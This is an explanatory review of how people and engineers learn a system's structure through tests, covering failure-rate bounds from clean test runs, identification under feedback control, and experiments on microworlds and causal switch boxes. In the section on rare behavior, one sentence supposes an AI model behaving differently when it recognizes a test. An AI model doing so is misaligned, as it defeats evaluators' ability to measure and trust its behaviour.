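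In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) proved that such a search is unavoidable in the worst case. She considered an unknown string of $n$ binary digits and an opponent who answers "no" to every guess as long as any other string remains possible. Each query then eliminates at most one string, so the learner needs $2^n - 1$ queries in the worst case. Equivalence queries help only if the learner may propose that no code opens the lock. If it must propose one specific code at a time, the counterexample to "the code is 123456" can be 123456 itself, which rules out only that code.

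In practice, it is rarely clear who could supply the counterexamples. Angluin doubted that even a human expert could reliably judge whether a whole model was correct. She instead proposed drawing cases at random, comparing the model with the machine on each, and accepting the model if they always agree. This guarantees only that the model is probably right about most cases drawn in the same way. A model in which the lock never opens would almost certainly pass, since it is right about 999,999 codes in a million.

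### Rare behavior

How much a run of clean tests proves is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a system fails in a share $p$ of its uses. The probability that $n$ independent tests all come out clean is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this probability to 5 percent and take logarithms:

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

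$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 percent. A system that fails 1 percent of the time would still pass all 300 tests about one time in 20, and would fail about 10,000 times in a million uses. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so lowering it to one failure in a million uses takes about three million tests without a failure.

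Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons, who might otherwise take a complication rate of zero as proof that an operation is safe. They credit the rule to the statistician Hanley and state it for more than 30 cases. With only ten cases and no complications, the exact bound is 26 percent, while the rule gives 30 percent.

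O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the tests have to be independent and the probability of failure constant. If a tester runs 30 different inputs ten times each on a system that always gives the same output for the same input, the 300 runs count as only 30 tests, and the bound is about 10 percent. An update to the system may change the failure rate, and so may the test itself if an AI model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

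The bound also applies to real use only if the tester draws the tests in the same proportions as real use. Somebody who enters 300 random codes into the combination lock will almost certainly find it shut every time, and could conclude that it opens on fewer than 1 percent of attempts. That is correct for random codes, but the owner, who knows the code, opens it on nearly every attempt. The bound gives no protection against a person who is deliberately looking for the input that causes a failure.

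Knowing a system's design can let the same number of tests give a much tighter bound on its failure rate. Suppose the design shows that a failure is possible only when two particular features are on together, which happens in one use out of 100. If the tester runs all 300 tests with both features on and none fails, the bound is 1 percent of those uses, or 0.01 percent of all uses. That is 100 failures in a million uses, compared with 10,000 without knowledge of the design. But the improvement depends entirely on the claim about the design, which these tests don't check.

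The calculation can also include earlier experience. In Bayesian statistics, a prior distribution represents what a person believed about the failure rate before the tests. If everything from 0 to 100 percent seemed equally likely, 300 clean tests give an expected failure rate of 1/302, or 0.33 percent. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for somebody with no particular knowledge, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to use real information where it exists. If experience with very similar systems counts as another 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound falls from 1 percent to about 0.23 percent. The article also warns that using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire when the figure goes into a further calculation or decision.

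### Learning while operating

So far the tester has been free to choose any input, but somebody who has to keep a system running usually isn't. Recall the microworld in which 45 units of medicine A at every step hold the level of Muron at 100. If a participant does this and nothing else, every step provides the same equation:

$$100 = 100a + 45b$$

The observations fit the true values, where the share that remains ($a$) is 0.1 and the effect of the medicine ($b$) is 2. They also fit $a = 0.55$ with $b = 1$, and $a = 1$ with $b = 0$. The last pair would mean that the medicine does nothing and the level stays the same on its own. A thousand more steps at the same dose would not rule out any of these pairs.

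System identification, the branch of engineering that estimates a system's equations from records of its inputs and outputs, has a name for what is missing. An input is persistently exciting if it keeps varying in enough different ways to separate all the unknown values. How much variation is enough depends on how many values there are. Suppose an input acts over three steps:

$$y_t = b_1 x_{t-1} + b_2 x_{t-2} + b_3 x_{t-3}$$

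If the input is always 1, the tester learns only the sum of the three weights. If the input alternates between 1 and 0, the output alternates between $b_2$ and $b_1 + b_3$, so the tester learns $b_2$ but can't separate the other two. Without noise, a single 1 followed by zeros, as in the PULSE strategy, gives the three weights one after another. With noise, one pulse isn't enough, and the input has to keep varying long enough for the tester to average out the errors. Switching the input on and off at random provides enough variation for any number of weights.

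Variation alone is not enough if the operator's own reactions produce it. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, show this with a small system under a fixed control rule. A heated room works the same way. Let $y$ be the number of degrees by which the temperature differs from its target, $x$ the change in the heater from its usual setting, and $e$ random disturbances such as drafts:

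$$y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + 0.5\,x_{t-1} + e_t$$

Suppose the operator turns the heater up by one unit for every degree below the target and down by one for every degree above it, so that $x = -y$. The equation becomes

$$y_t = 0.3\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

The record shows only the difference between the two original numbers, 0.3. Any other pair with the same difference fits equally well, including 0.3 and 0, which would mean the heater has no effect and the room quickly returns to its target by itself. The heater setting and the temperature are confounded because one always follows the other. Gustavsson and colleagues point out that knowing the operator's rule doesn't help. They also show that some common methods, which use only correlations, recover the operator's rule in reverse. In this room, such a method would associate each extra unit of heating with a temperature one degree lower.

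One remedy is to change the rule. If the operator reacts half as strongly for a while, the record shows 0.55 instead of 0.3. The two equations, $a - b = 0.3$ and $a - 0.5b = 0.55$, have only one solution, the true pair 0.8 and 0.5. Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström proved in *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* that switching between rules can always make a linear system as identifiable as it would be without feedback. The number of rules needed depends only on the number of inputs and outputs. Another remedy is to add small random changes to the heater setting. Outside knowledge also works, since an engineer who knows from the insulation that the first number is 0.8 can calculate the second.

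The weaker rule makes the typical departure from the target about 14 percent larger. Smaller experiments disturb the system less but take longer, because an input that varies a tenth as much needs about 100 times as many readings to reach the same precision at the same noise level. A skilled operator who keeps the output almost constant while barely changing the input therefore produces very little evidence about the system's structure. This may be one reason why having a target hinders learning in microworlds.

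Sometimes the operator can't suspend control. Gustavsson and colleagues mention factories where safety or production rules it out, and economic and biological systems where the feedback is part of the system. Feedback does not always prevent identification, and they note that the most informative experiment may even require it. Gevers and colleagues (2009), in *Identification and the Information Matrix*, examine when natural disturbances provide enough variation without deliberate changes to the input, and find that this depends mainly on how complex the control rule is.

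The engineer cannot tell from the data whether that condition holds. Gustavsson and colleagues show that under a fixed linear rule without random variation, a more complicated system can produce exactly the same relation between inputs and outputs as the true one. To know whether the record is enough to identify the system, the engineer must again know in advance a limit on the system's memory, meaning how many past steps affect the present.

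## Microworld experiments: how adults explore simulated systems

Four trials are enough to find every weight in a linear system with three inputs, if one trial leaves all the inputs at zero. Adults in microworld experiments usually get several times as many, yet their diagrams of the system still tend to contain errors. Some participants never run the right trials, while others run them but misread the results. Their success also depends on factors unrelated to the system's structure, such as whether they already know the target and what the experimenter has named the variables.

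### Exploring with and without a target

Vollmeyer, Burns and Holyoak (1996), in *The Impact of Goal Specificity on Strategy Use and the Acquisition of Problem Structure*, gave students a simulated tank in which four inputs affected four species. In their first experiment, students who made more use of the strategy of varying one thing at a time (VOTAT) learned more of the structure and controlled the tank better. But the students chose their own strategies, so those who used VOTAT may have been better at this kind of task to begin with.

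The second experiment dealt with this by assigning the conditions. Vollmeyer and colleagues taught some of the students a systematic strategy and left the others to find their own. They also told only some students the target before exploration began. Students who knew the target could reach it but learned less about how the tank worked. When the target changed, they did worse than students who had explored systematically without a target.

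A likely reason is that steering and exploring require different trials. A student trying to reach a target looks at how far each species is from the desired number and picks inputs that should narrow the gaps. Usually several species are off target, so the student changes several inputs together, which confounds their effects. Beckmann and Goode (2013), in *The benefit of being naïve and knowing it*, make this point about control in general. They also note that participants in Vollmeyer's experiments who knew about a later target practiced reaching it during the exploration phase, even though they were told to explore.

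*Observation Can Be as Effective as Action in Problem Solving* found that a target hinders even people who only watch, so poor trials are probably not the whole explanation. A target may also affect what people pay attention to.

*Goal Specificity and Learning*, a review of this research, compares several theories. According to cognitive load theory, working toward a target takes up so much of a person's limited working memory that little is left for learning. Vollmeyer and colleagues proposed instead that people can search either among possible rules or among possible states of the system, and that a target draws them toward searching among states. The review also covers experiments by other researchers in which specific goals helped people learn. Those researchers argue that a goal's effect depends on whether it suits what the person should learn. For example, "find out whether medicine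 B alone can raise Muron" is a specific goal, but a participant can achieve it only by making an informative probe. The harm may therefore come from output targets in particular, which a person can reach without understanding the system.

### What practice on one system teaches about another

Schoppek and Fischer tested whether people who have learned to explore one kind of microworld can use that skill on another. In MicroDYN, nothing changes until the participant clicks. Dynamis2, the simulation with the three medicines, recalculates the blood levels every second for 250 seconds, whatever the participant does. Participants therefore have to watch the levels, work out what their last dose did and plan the next one at the same time.

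The experiment had 165 participants, all students in Heidelberg or Bayreuth, and the analysis included 162 of them. Schoppek and Fischer assigned the participants at random to four groups. One group worked on MicroDYN twice and another on Dynamis2 twice, with two days between the sessions. The other two groups did one of each, in opposite orders.

On a scale where zero is about average, students who began with Dynamis2 scored -0.21 on it. Those who had already practiced on other Dynamis2 systems scored 0.24, and those who had practiced on MicroDYN scored -0.03. The amount of transfer is the benefit of practicing on MicroDYN as a share of the benefit of practicing on Dynamis2 itself:

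$$\frac{-0.03 - (-0.21)}{0.24 - (-0.21)} = \frac{0.18}{0.45} = 40\%$$

Working with Dynamis2 first did not similarly help students with MicroDYN. Those who came to MicroDYN after Dynamis2 scored 6.75 out of 12, compared with 6.90 for those who began with MicroDYN. Schoppek and Fischer had predicted this difference between the two orders because they expected the real-time system to demand so much attention that students would learn little they could use elsewhere.

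The benefit of practicing on MicroDYN was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. The experiment also had only about a 70 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed some transfer from Dynamis2 to MicroDYN.

Schoppek and Fischer expected students to carry VOTAT (varying one thing at a time) over from MicroDYN to Dynamis2. They predicted that students who used the strategy in Dynamis2 would control the system better, that practice on MicroDYN would lead students to use it more in Dynamis2, and that the students who used it most in MicroDYN would later do best in Dynamis2. They found little support for the first and third predictions, so they searched the logs for other strategies and found zero-input trials (in the PULSE version).

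| | VOTAT | Zero-input trials |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between use in Dynamis2 and control of Dynamis2 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Use in Dynamis2 without earlier practice | 82% of inputs | 1.85 times |
| Use in Dynamis2 after practice on MicroDYN | 89% of inputs | 5.24 times |
| Correlation between use in MicroDYN and later control of Dynamis2 | 0.27 | 0.46 |

Practice on MicroDYN almost tripled the number of zero-input trials. It had little room to increase the use of VOTAT, because students without any practice already changed 82 percent of the inputs in isolation at least once. Schoppek and Fischer suspect that some of these changes were a byproduct of the real-time display and that the students never analyzed them. A student who changes one medicine and then pauses for five seconds for any reason is scored as using VOTAT.

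The result makes sense because every Dynamis2 system in the experiment had autonomous change, compared with half of the MicroDYN systems. A student needs a zero-input trial to separate such change from the effect of an input. MicroDYN probably also makes this easier to discover because nothing moves until the student clicks.

Schoppek and Fischer identified the role of zero-input trials only after seeing the data, so the finding needs confirmation in a new sample. The students also chose how often to make such trials, and those who made many may simply have been more careful. An earlier study by Schoppek does provide some experimental support. Participants who were taught this strategy for a similar system learned more about its structure than participants without the training.

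Participants who learned the structure didn't always control the system well either. Across the three Dynamis2 systems, structural knowledge and control performance correlated at 0.41, and within single systems the correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.48. One participant whose diagrams were well below average still brought Muron and a second substance close to their targets, while others drew good diagrams and controlled the system badly. Schoppek and Fischer conclude that only some people rely on structural knowledge, and they suggest that available working memory may help determine who does.

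### Familiar names for the variables

In 1994 Jens Beckmann found that, contrary to what one might expect, school and university students learned significantly less about a system's equations when its variables had meaningful names. He presented the same equations in two versions. In the first, light, water and heat affected a cherry tree's cherries, leaves and beetles. In the second, controls A, B and C affected displays X, Y and Z on a machine.

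One possible reason was that people given a cherry tree set themselves the target of growing cherries. Another was that they think they already know how a cherry tree works and don't check. To test these explanations, Beckmann and Goode gave 80 first-year psychology students in Sydney the same system with one of four sets of labels: the full cherry tree, the full machine, familiar names for the inputs only, or familiar names for the outputs only. If self-set targets were the problem, familiar output names, rather than familiar input names, should impair learning, because people have no reason to want more of an output called display X.

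The system had six of 12 possible links. Nine of the possible links ran from an input to an output, and three ran from an output to itself. Before touching the system, each student recorded which links they expected. They then had 21 trials and updated a causal diagram after each one. The score was the share of real links a student drew minus the share of nonexistent links they drew. A student who drew four of the six real links and one of the six nonexistent ones would score 4/6 - 1/6, or 0.5. A student who drew all 12 links, or none, would score zero.

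| Familiar names for | Links assumed in advance | Trials changing one input or none (of 21) | Final knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | 5.75 | 9.55 | 0.04 |
| Inputs only | 4.74 | 9.42 | 0.17 |
| Outputs only | 2.85 | 9.05 | 0.23 |
| Neither | 2.05 | 12.43 | 0.33 |

Students with the full cherry tree learned almost nothing over 21 trials of exploration. They ended up knowing no more about the system than a computer that filled in diagrams at random, which scored 0.01. The system wasn't designed to mislead them, and their initial assumptions were right about as often as they were wrong, with an average score of -0.01.

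The results give little support to the idea of self-set targets. When Beckmann and Goode compared the two versions with familiar outputs to the two without, neither knowledge nor control differed significantly. The difference in knowledge came close to significance, but the first pair included the full cherry tree and the second included the full machine, so the difference also reflects the total number of familiar names. Comparing only the two mixed versions avoids this problem, and in that comparison the students with familiar outputs did slightly better. However, Beckmann and Goode could not tell directly whether anybody was pursuing a target, and they concede that perhaps nobody was, in which case the experiment could not show how self-set targets affect learning.

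The evidence for untested assumptions is stronger. Eleven of the 20 students with the full cherry tree made six or more assumptions in advance, compared with three of the 21 with the machine. Across all four versions, students who made many assumptions explored less systematically, learned less and controlled the system less well. The experimenters assigned the labels but not the number of assumptions, so part of this pattern may have another cause. For example, a hasty student might fill in the first diagram without much thought and also explore carelessly. Beckmann and Goode think assumptions are harmful only when students fail to test them.

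With the full cherry tree, students still steered the system better than random inputs would have, although they had learned almost nothing about its structure. Beckmann and Goode attribute this to trial and error. A person can repeat an input that helps and reverse one that takes the system further from the target. They therefore advise researchers not to treat success at control as a measure of what somebody has learned.

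Labels can also help when they suggest the right answer, although the evidence is disputed. Beckmann and Goode describe an experiment by Burns and Vollmeyer in which some participants saw obvious links, such as hot water raising the temperature, while others saw uninformative ones, such as lime raising oxygenation. Participants with the obvious labels knew more at the start but not at the end. In another experiment, by Lazonder and colleagues, participants with informative labels began six points ahead on a 12-point scale. They gained 3.56 points during exploration, while participants with abstract labels gained 9.05. Lazonder and colleagues concluded from the final scores that concrete labels help, while Beckmann and Goode concluded from the gains that they hinder learning. The gains exaggerate the harm, because a person who starts six points ahead has at most six points left to gain. Even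 so, participants with informative labels finished only about half a point ahead, although the labels had already given them half of the answer.

If untested assumptions are the problem, telling people how to treat their assumptions might help. Beckmann, Birney and Goode (2017), in *Beyond Psychometrics*, tried this with 240 students at two Australian universities. Half worked with a simulated cherry tree and half with a "black box" that had neutral labels. Within each half, some students were told to start by assuming that no links existed and to find the ones that did. The others were told to assume that every link existed and to eliminate the ones that did not. Every student had 14 trials.

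The table shows how many students used VOTAT on all three inputs, and how many did so after a zero-input trial. The sequence had to occur only once in the 14 trials to count.

| Labels and starting assumption | Neither | VOTAT only | Zero-input trial, then VOTAT | Knowledge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no links | 3 | 28 | 26 | 0.57 |
| Neutral, all links | 15 | 25 | 19 | 0.41 |
| Cherry tree, no links | 18 | 33 | 12 | 0.20 |
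| Cherry tree, all links | 14 | 34 | 13 | 0.33 |

Thirty-nine percent of students with neutral labels carried out the full sequence the system required, compared with 20 percent of those with the cherry tree. The odds of exploring more systematically were 2.24 times as high with neutral labels.

The effect of the instruction depended on the labels. Students with the black box learned more when they started by assuming no links, while students with the cherry tree learned more when they started by assuming all of them. Beckmann and colleagues explain this by saying that it is hard to ignore what one believes about cherry trees. Among students told to assume no links, those with the cherry tree were already more inclined to draw links after the first trial than those with the black box. Starting with every link may work better for cherry tree students because they can test their beliefs instead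 of having to ignore them. With neutral labels, students have few beliefs to test, and starting with every link only gives them a diagram full of arbitrary arrows to remove. Assuming every link helped students with the cherry tree but did not undo the effect of the labels, since both cherry tree groups still scored below both black box groups.

### From a good probe to the right conclusion

The same table shows that making informative trials is only part of the task. The two cherry tree groups explored in almost the same way. Forty-five of 63 students in one group and 47 of 61 in the other used VOTAT on every input at least once, and 12 and 13 students, respectively, began with a zero-input trial. Yet the group that started by assuming that all links existed learned noticeably more. The categories are coarse, so the groups may have differed in ways the table doesn't show. But the instruction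 probably changed what students concluded from their trials more than the trials themselves.

VOTAT was not enough in the most successful group either. With neutral labels and no assumed links, 54 of 57 students used it on every input, but the average score was 0.57, where a perfect diagram would score close to 1. Some of the shortfall must come from the 28 students who left out the zero-input trial or ran it too late. Students can also run a good set of trials and misread them. They may compare an output with the wrong earlier value, attribute a change to the input they expected to matter, or record "no effect" when an output stays still because the input is canceling out a decay. By the end, students in all four groups had come to favor drawing a link when they were unsure whether it existed.

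*VOTAT in Action* examines this difference between making a probe and using it. It places VOTAT among what education researchers call epistemic activities, the things people do to gain knowledge, such as forming a hypothesis. The study used MicroDYN tasks to separate participants who completed the full VOTAT loop from those who completed only part of it and those who did not use the strategy. The three groups differed in how they approached the problem, how they formed hypotheses and how efficiently they made decisions. A score that only records whether someone changed each input singly would group together people with very different habits of reasoning. Because the groups were based on participants' own behavior, the differences don't establish that completing the loop improves reasoning. People who reason well may also be more likely to complete it.

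Drawing the right conclusion also requires keeping track of several comparisons. A student has to compare two trials to calculate each weight, so a system with three outputs requires three comparisons for every input. Schoppek and Fischer assume that VOTAT places a heavy load on working memory, although they did not test this directly. They add that a difficult system leaves less capacity for learning a strategy, and they recommend that people practice on simple systems first.

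### Small systems and large ones

Funke, who introduced the linear equations these microworlds run on, doubts that findings from small systems apply to large ones. He agrees that people need causal knowledge to control either kind. They can get it by experimenting in a small system, where they do best to ignore what they already know about the subject. But he argues that controlled exploration is "nearly impossible" in a large system, so people have to rely on general knowledge and rules of thumb.

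In Tailorshop, a simulated shirt business, testing a dozen variables by changing one a month would take all 12 months, and participants would have to keep the business solvent in the meantime. Each month's result would also depend on earlier decisions. Participants do better to assume, without testing, that a "Machine 100" makes twice as many shirts as a "Machine 50" and that workers care more about their salary than about other benefits.

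Even a correct assumption of this kind is much vaguer than what a MicroDYN participant can learn. Someone who correctly assumes that higher pay makes workers more satisfied still doesn't know how much a raise from 900 to 1,000 would achieve, whether the next raise would achieve as much, or whether the effect depends on something else. In the linear microworlds, the effects of the inputs always add up, so an input's effect never depends on anything else. Experiments with them therefore can't show whether adults who use VOTAT would notice an interaction, or what they would do if they suspected one.

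Beckmann's cherry tree suggests that relying on existing knowledge has its own risks. The students had 14 or 21 trials and could have checked every assumption in four, but many didn't. In a large system, checking takes far more work. *Complex Problem Solving* describes an "emergency reaction" in which people who face a complex system reflect less on their actions and act faster and more riskily. They also form more sweeping hypotheses and test them less. If so, people do the least testing in complex systems, where they also depend most on their existing beliefs.

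Greiff and Martin (2014), who use small systems to measure problem-solving ability, replied to Funke in *What you see is what you (don't) get*. They object that large simulations may not measure any distinct ability. They cite a 1999 study by Süß in which people who did well in one large microworld tended to do well in two others, but the correlation was no longer significant once Süß took account of intelligence and prior knowledge. They also point out that some simulations have up to 1,000 variables, which may leave participants with little choice but to guess or rely on general reasoning. It is also not clear that such simulations are as realistic as they look, since experience with the real situation doesn't reliably lead to better decisions in the simulated one. Greiff and Martin reject the suggestion that small systems require no sophisticated strategies, and argue that researchers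 should use measurement, not task analysis, to determine whether large and small systems require the same thinking.

This is a good reply about testing people, but it mostly doesn't answer Funke's point about exploration. A simulation can be a poor test of ability and still represent the conditions in which people have to act. If its size forces participants to guess, that supports his claim that they can't analyze it by experiment. Schoppek and Fischer, who also work with small systems, accept that VOTAT has limits outside the laboratory. A pilot in an emergency, for example, shouldn't try the controls one at a time to see what they do. Schoppek and Fischer think people rarely have to discover a causal structure by systematic exploration, and they give scientific research, drug trials, troubleshooting in organizations and psychotherapy as cases that come close to requiring it.

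Measurements so far suggest that skill with one small system carries over better to other small systems than to large ones. In Schoppek and Fischer's experiment, MicroDYN scores accounted for 15 percent of the variation in Dynamis2 scores beyond what a reasoning test explained. They also cite a 2015 study by Greiff and others, which found that, again after allowing for reasoning, MicroDYN had a 24 percent overlap with a test made of small finite state machines but only 7 percent with Tailorshop. Funke and several colleagues disputed the Tailorshop result because participants had played a single round with no separate exploration phase, so they had little chance to use any exploration strategy they knew.

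## Causal learning experiments: how people choose interventions

Microworld researchers usually give participants credit for varying one thing at a time (VOTAT) in the logged trials, even if a different set of trials would have revealed more. Psychologists who study causal learning often score each probe separately. They work out what the participant could know from the results so far, calculate the expected information gain of every available probe, and compare the participant's choice with the best one.

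Researchers can score a test by comparing the information it provides with what the best available test would provide. If only one of six switches on a box works, for example, turning on a single switch first provides, on average, 65 percent of the information gained by turning on three, which is the best first test. This scoring also identifies wasted tests by people who reach the right answer. But it assumes that participants believe the instructions and remember every earlier result, so a low score can come from doubt or forgetting as well as from a poor choice of test.

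### One working switch or five

Coenen and colleagues built a wooden box with six switches and a wheel that spun if any working switch was on. They told 15 people that only one switch worked and another 15 that all but one worked, and asked both groups to find the odd one out. Each person started with six 50-cent tokens, paid one per test, and kept the rest if they named the right switch.

When five switches worked and one was broken, 14 of 15 people tested them one at a time. When only one switch worked, only four of 15 people tested them this way. Everyone in that group who consistently turned on several switches at once turned on exactly half of the remaining candidates, though nobody had taught them to. All 15 people looking for the working switch found it, compared with 12 of the 15 looking for the broken one.

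Halving saves only two thirds of a test on a box of this size, or about 33 cents, so the incentive to use it was weak. The second experiment strengthened the incentive by giving 131 people an online version with 4, 6, 10 or 20 switches. With four or six switches and only one that worked, testing one at a time was still at least as common as testing several together. With more switches, more people tested several together, though not always half. Some people with 20 switches turned on only six, which eliminates 8.4 candidates on average, compared with 10 for halving and 1.9 for a single switch, so they still got most of the benefit of halving.

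People looking for the one broken switch took 8.9 tests on average, compared with 4.2 for people looking for the one working switch. They named the right switch 43 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the other group. Finding the broken switch is slower because the task has no shortcut, but many of them also gave up too early. Twenty-four people stopped and guessed while they still had money to gain, and a guess was worth at least as much as another test for only two of them.

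People who test switches one at a time even when they know that only one works may be doing so by default. In the third experiment, Coenen and colleagues gave 57 people six switches without saying how many worked, and 58 percent began with a single switch while 10 percent began with three. This does not establish a bias. If each switch is as likely to work as not, turning on one provides 1 bit of information, turning on two provides 0.81 and turning on three provides 0.54. A person who knows nothing about the box should therefore start with one.

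The fourth experiment was a better test of habit. Thirty-seven people worked through five boxes in a row, with a reminder before each that only one of its six switches worked. Fourteen began the first box by testing a single switch, and only one of them had changed to halving by the fifth. People who tested one switch at a time made about as many tests as the others, roughly three per box, but had enough evidence to identify the working switch on only 78 percent of boxes, compared with 95 percent for the others. Still, five boxes may be too few for someone to notice that halving saves two thirds of a test per box.

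Coenen and colleagues offer several explanations for the habit of testing one switch at a time, but their experiments can't distinguish among them. This method is easier on memory because each result concerns only one switch. Schools also teach it as the way to do experiments. And people may have learned from ordinary switches and lights to expect more than one switch to work.

Many participants also paid for redundant tests. A third of the people in the first experiment and 21 percent in the second ran at least one more test after their results had already determined the answer. Over the five boxes of the last experiment, this share fell from 19 to 5 percent, but the decline narrowly missed statistical significance.

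### Children who change several things at once

In science education, changing several things at once counts as an error because it confounds their effects. Classic studies report that children need a lot of instruction to stop doing it and start to apply the lesson to new problems only at about age ten.

Bramley, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Children’s failure to control variables may reflect adaptive decision-making*, argue that changing several things at once is sensible when few of them matter. Someone looking for a cure for a new plant disease can expect most treatments to do nothing, so it makes sense to try several together until a combination helps. Children who change several things in a classroom task may be applying a strategy that works well elsewhere.

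Bramley and colleagues tested whether children adapt to causal sparsity by giving a similar six-switch box to 104 children aged 7 to 13 in museums. The table covers the 92 with complete records and classifies their strategies by the tests they made while at least four switches were still candidates.

| Age | Working switches | Tested one at a time | Tested several at a time | Mixed | Found the switch |
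|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–9 | 1 of 6 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 13 of 21 |
| 10–13 | 1 of 6 | 8 | 15 | 3 | 23 of 26 |
| 7–9 | 5 of 6 | 19 | 1 | 5 | 16 of 25 |
| 10–13 | 5 of 6 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 of 20 |

Children in both age groups tested several switches together more often when only one switch worked. When five worked, 29 of the 45 children tested one switch at a time throughout, without being told to. This is good evidence that many children can run a controlled test without training if they know that the problem requires one. Older children were more likely to test several switches together, which is the opposite of what the education studies would suggest.

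The experiment is weaker evidence about why children fail in the classroom, because none of these children also did a classroom task. It therefore can't show that those who fail expect few causes. Nine of the 23 older children who knew that five switches worked also began badly by turning on several, which was certain to light the lamp and so gave them no information. Bramley and colleagues suggest that these children may have had ideas about electrical circuits that conflicted with the instructions.

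The younger children had a different difficulty, in that they could apparently choose an informative test but not yet make full use of the result. Turning on three switches and seeing the light come on is useful only if the child then works out which of the three was responsible. Among children who tested several switches at a time when only one worked, all 15 of the older children found it, but only two of the six younger children did.

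The argument for teaching students to change one variable at a time is strongest when they get only one test. Coenen and colleagues note that classroom studies often give a child a single choice between a test that changes one variable and a test that changes several. Without a second test, changing several variables can't identify the cause. Testing half the variables at once also helps little if most of them matter, as light, water and fertilizer all do for a plant. It is fair to count changing several variables as an error in those tasks, but wrong to teach that it is always an error. Changing only one variable can also mislead. Bramley and colleagues point out that a pupil who varies the fertilizer on plants that get no water will conclude that fertilizer has no effect. Both groups would rather teach students several strategies and when to use each.

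### Networks without fixed inputs

The switch boxes and microworlds label which variables are inputs, but *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (Bramley, Dayan and colleagues, 2017) reports experiments in which any component might affect any other. Participants saw three or four gray circles on a screen. In each test, they could fix some circles on, fix others off and leave the rest free, then watch which free ones lit up. The links between circles sometimes failed, and circles sometimes lit up by chance. After every test, participants drew arrows to show which links they believed existed. Three components can form 25 networks without loops, four can form 543, and five can form 29,281.

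In a network like this, a component that a person leaves alone can still change. Suppose X turns on Y and Y turns on Z. If the person turns on X and leaves the others free, both will usually turn on. The same happens if X also has a direct link to Z, so this test can't distinguish the two networks. To tell them apart, the person has to turn on X while holding Y off. Z will then usually stay off unless the direct link exists. In MicroDYN, the other inputs stay where the participant put them, so changing one input is enough to isolate its effect.

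These participants' most common test turned one component on and left everything else free. In the first new experiment, with 120 people recruited online, only 12 percent of tests on three-component networks turned one component on and fixed another off. In the second, with 111 students, 38 percent did. Coenen and colleagues later described these participants as often holding most variables constant to test one relationship at a time, but that is true of only some of the tests.

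A tester who always chose the most informative probe would also begin by turning on single components, but would use such tests less than half the time by the end, when the remaining doubts would be about whether links were direct or indirect. Participants in the first experiment changed much less, with single-component tests falling from 57 percent of their first choices to 50 percent of their last.

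Participants judged 56 percent of the possible links correctly in the first experiment's three-component problems and 61 percent in the second experiment, compared with 33 percent for guessing. They also stayed close to their previous answers. In the first experiment, participants had to redraw every link after each test because the screen did not keep their last diagram, yet on three-component networks they changed only 0.92 of the three links on average. A simulated learner that drew a new diagram each time, choosing networks in proportion to how well they fit all the evidence, would have changed 1.47. The more successful participants changed fewer links than the others, so the small revisions were not simply a failure to learn.

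Bramley and colleagues explain this by the limits of memory and attention. They propose that a person learns a network roughly as follows:

1. The person keeps one diagram in mind and remembers only the results since it last changed.
2. After a new result, the person picks one link and considers whether adding, removing or reversing it would fit those results better, assuming that the rest of the diagram is right.
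3. The person may do the same for another link or two, and then stops.
4. If the diagram has changed, the person forgets the results that led to the change, since the new diagram already reflects them.

The philosopher Otto Neurath compared scientists to sailors who have to rebuild their ship at sea, replacing one beam at a time while the others keep them afloat. A person learning a causal network can likewise revise one link at a time while holding the others fixed. With four components, the person has to track only six links instead of comparing 543 possible networks. However, an early mistake can last, because the person has forgotten the evidence against it and judges later links as if it were correct.

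The account also explains why people so rarely hold a component off. People who have already drawn the path from X through Y to Z can see that they need to hold Y off to test for a direct link from X to Z. If they consider X and Z before drawing that path, they have no reason to hold Y off and will draw a direct arrow when Z lights up.

In the second experiment, students also predicted each result before seeing it. Their predictions matched their current diagram slightly better than they matched an average over all the plausible networks. When Bramley and colleagues asked them to explain their tests of one network, most students said they began by trying to find out what a particular component affected and then moved on to single links. Only five of the 111 gave the same kind of explanation for all six tests.

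The evidence for the exact procedure is less convincing. Bramley and colleagues fitted six models to 370 people, including 139 from an earlier experiment. Their own model fit best overall, but it was the best fit for only 85 people. Another 102 were closer to a rule of keeping a diagram until a result surprised them, then replacing it using all the evidence so far, which requires a good memory. Eighty were closer to a rule of drawing an arrow from whatever they had turned on to whatever lit up. Only 28 were best described as weighing every possible network. Most people therefore seem to work with one diagram at a time, but they differ in how they revise it.

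### Indirect effects

Davis, Bramley and Rehder (2020), in *Causal Structure Learning in Continuous Systems*, found the same difficulty with indirect links when variables move continuously. Thirty adults explored 23 systems, each with three sliders that moved on their own, for 45 seconds per system. Every tenth of a second, the value $v_i$ of slider $i$ changed by

$$\Delta v_i = 0.1\left(\sum_j \theta_{ji} v_j - v_i\right) + \text{noise}$$

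where $\theta_{ji}$ is the effect of slider $j$ on slider $i$: 1 for a normal link, -1 for an inverse link and 0 for none. Each slider therefore moved a tenth of the way toward a value that its causes determined, plus a random jitter. Participants could drag a slider or hold it in place, but only one at a time, and had to classify all six possible links.

Participants moved every slider at least once in more than 99 percent of the trials, usually to one end of its range or from one end to the other. They classified 82 percent of the links correctly, compared with the 33 percent expected from guessing. They got 79 percent of systems with one link entirely right, but only 7 percent of systems with four.

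In 82 percent of their errors, participants added a link that didn't exist. They did worst when one slider affected another only through the third. They correctly left out the direct link in only 16 percent of these cases, which is worse than guessing.

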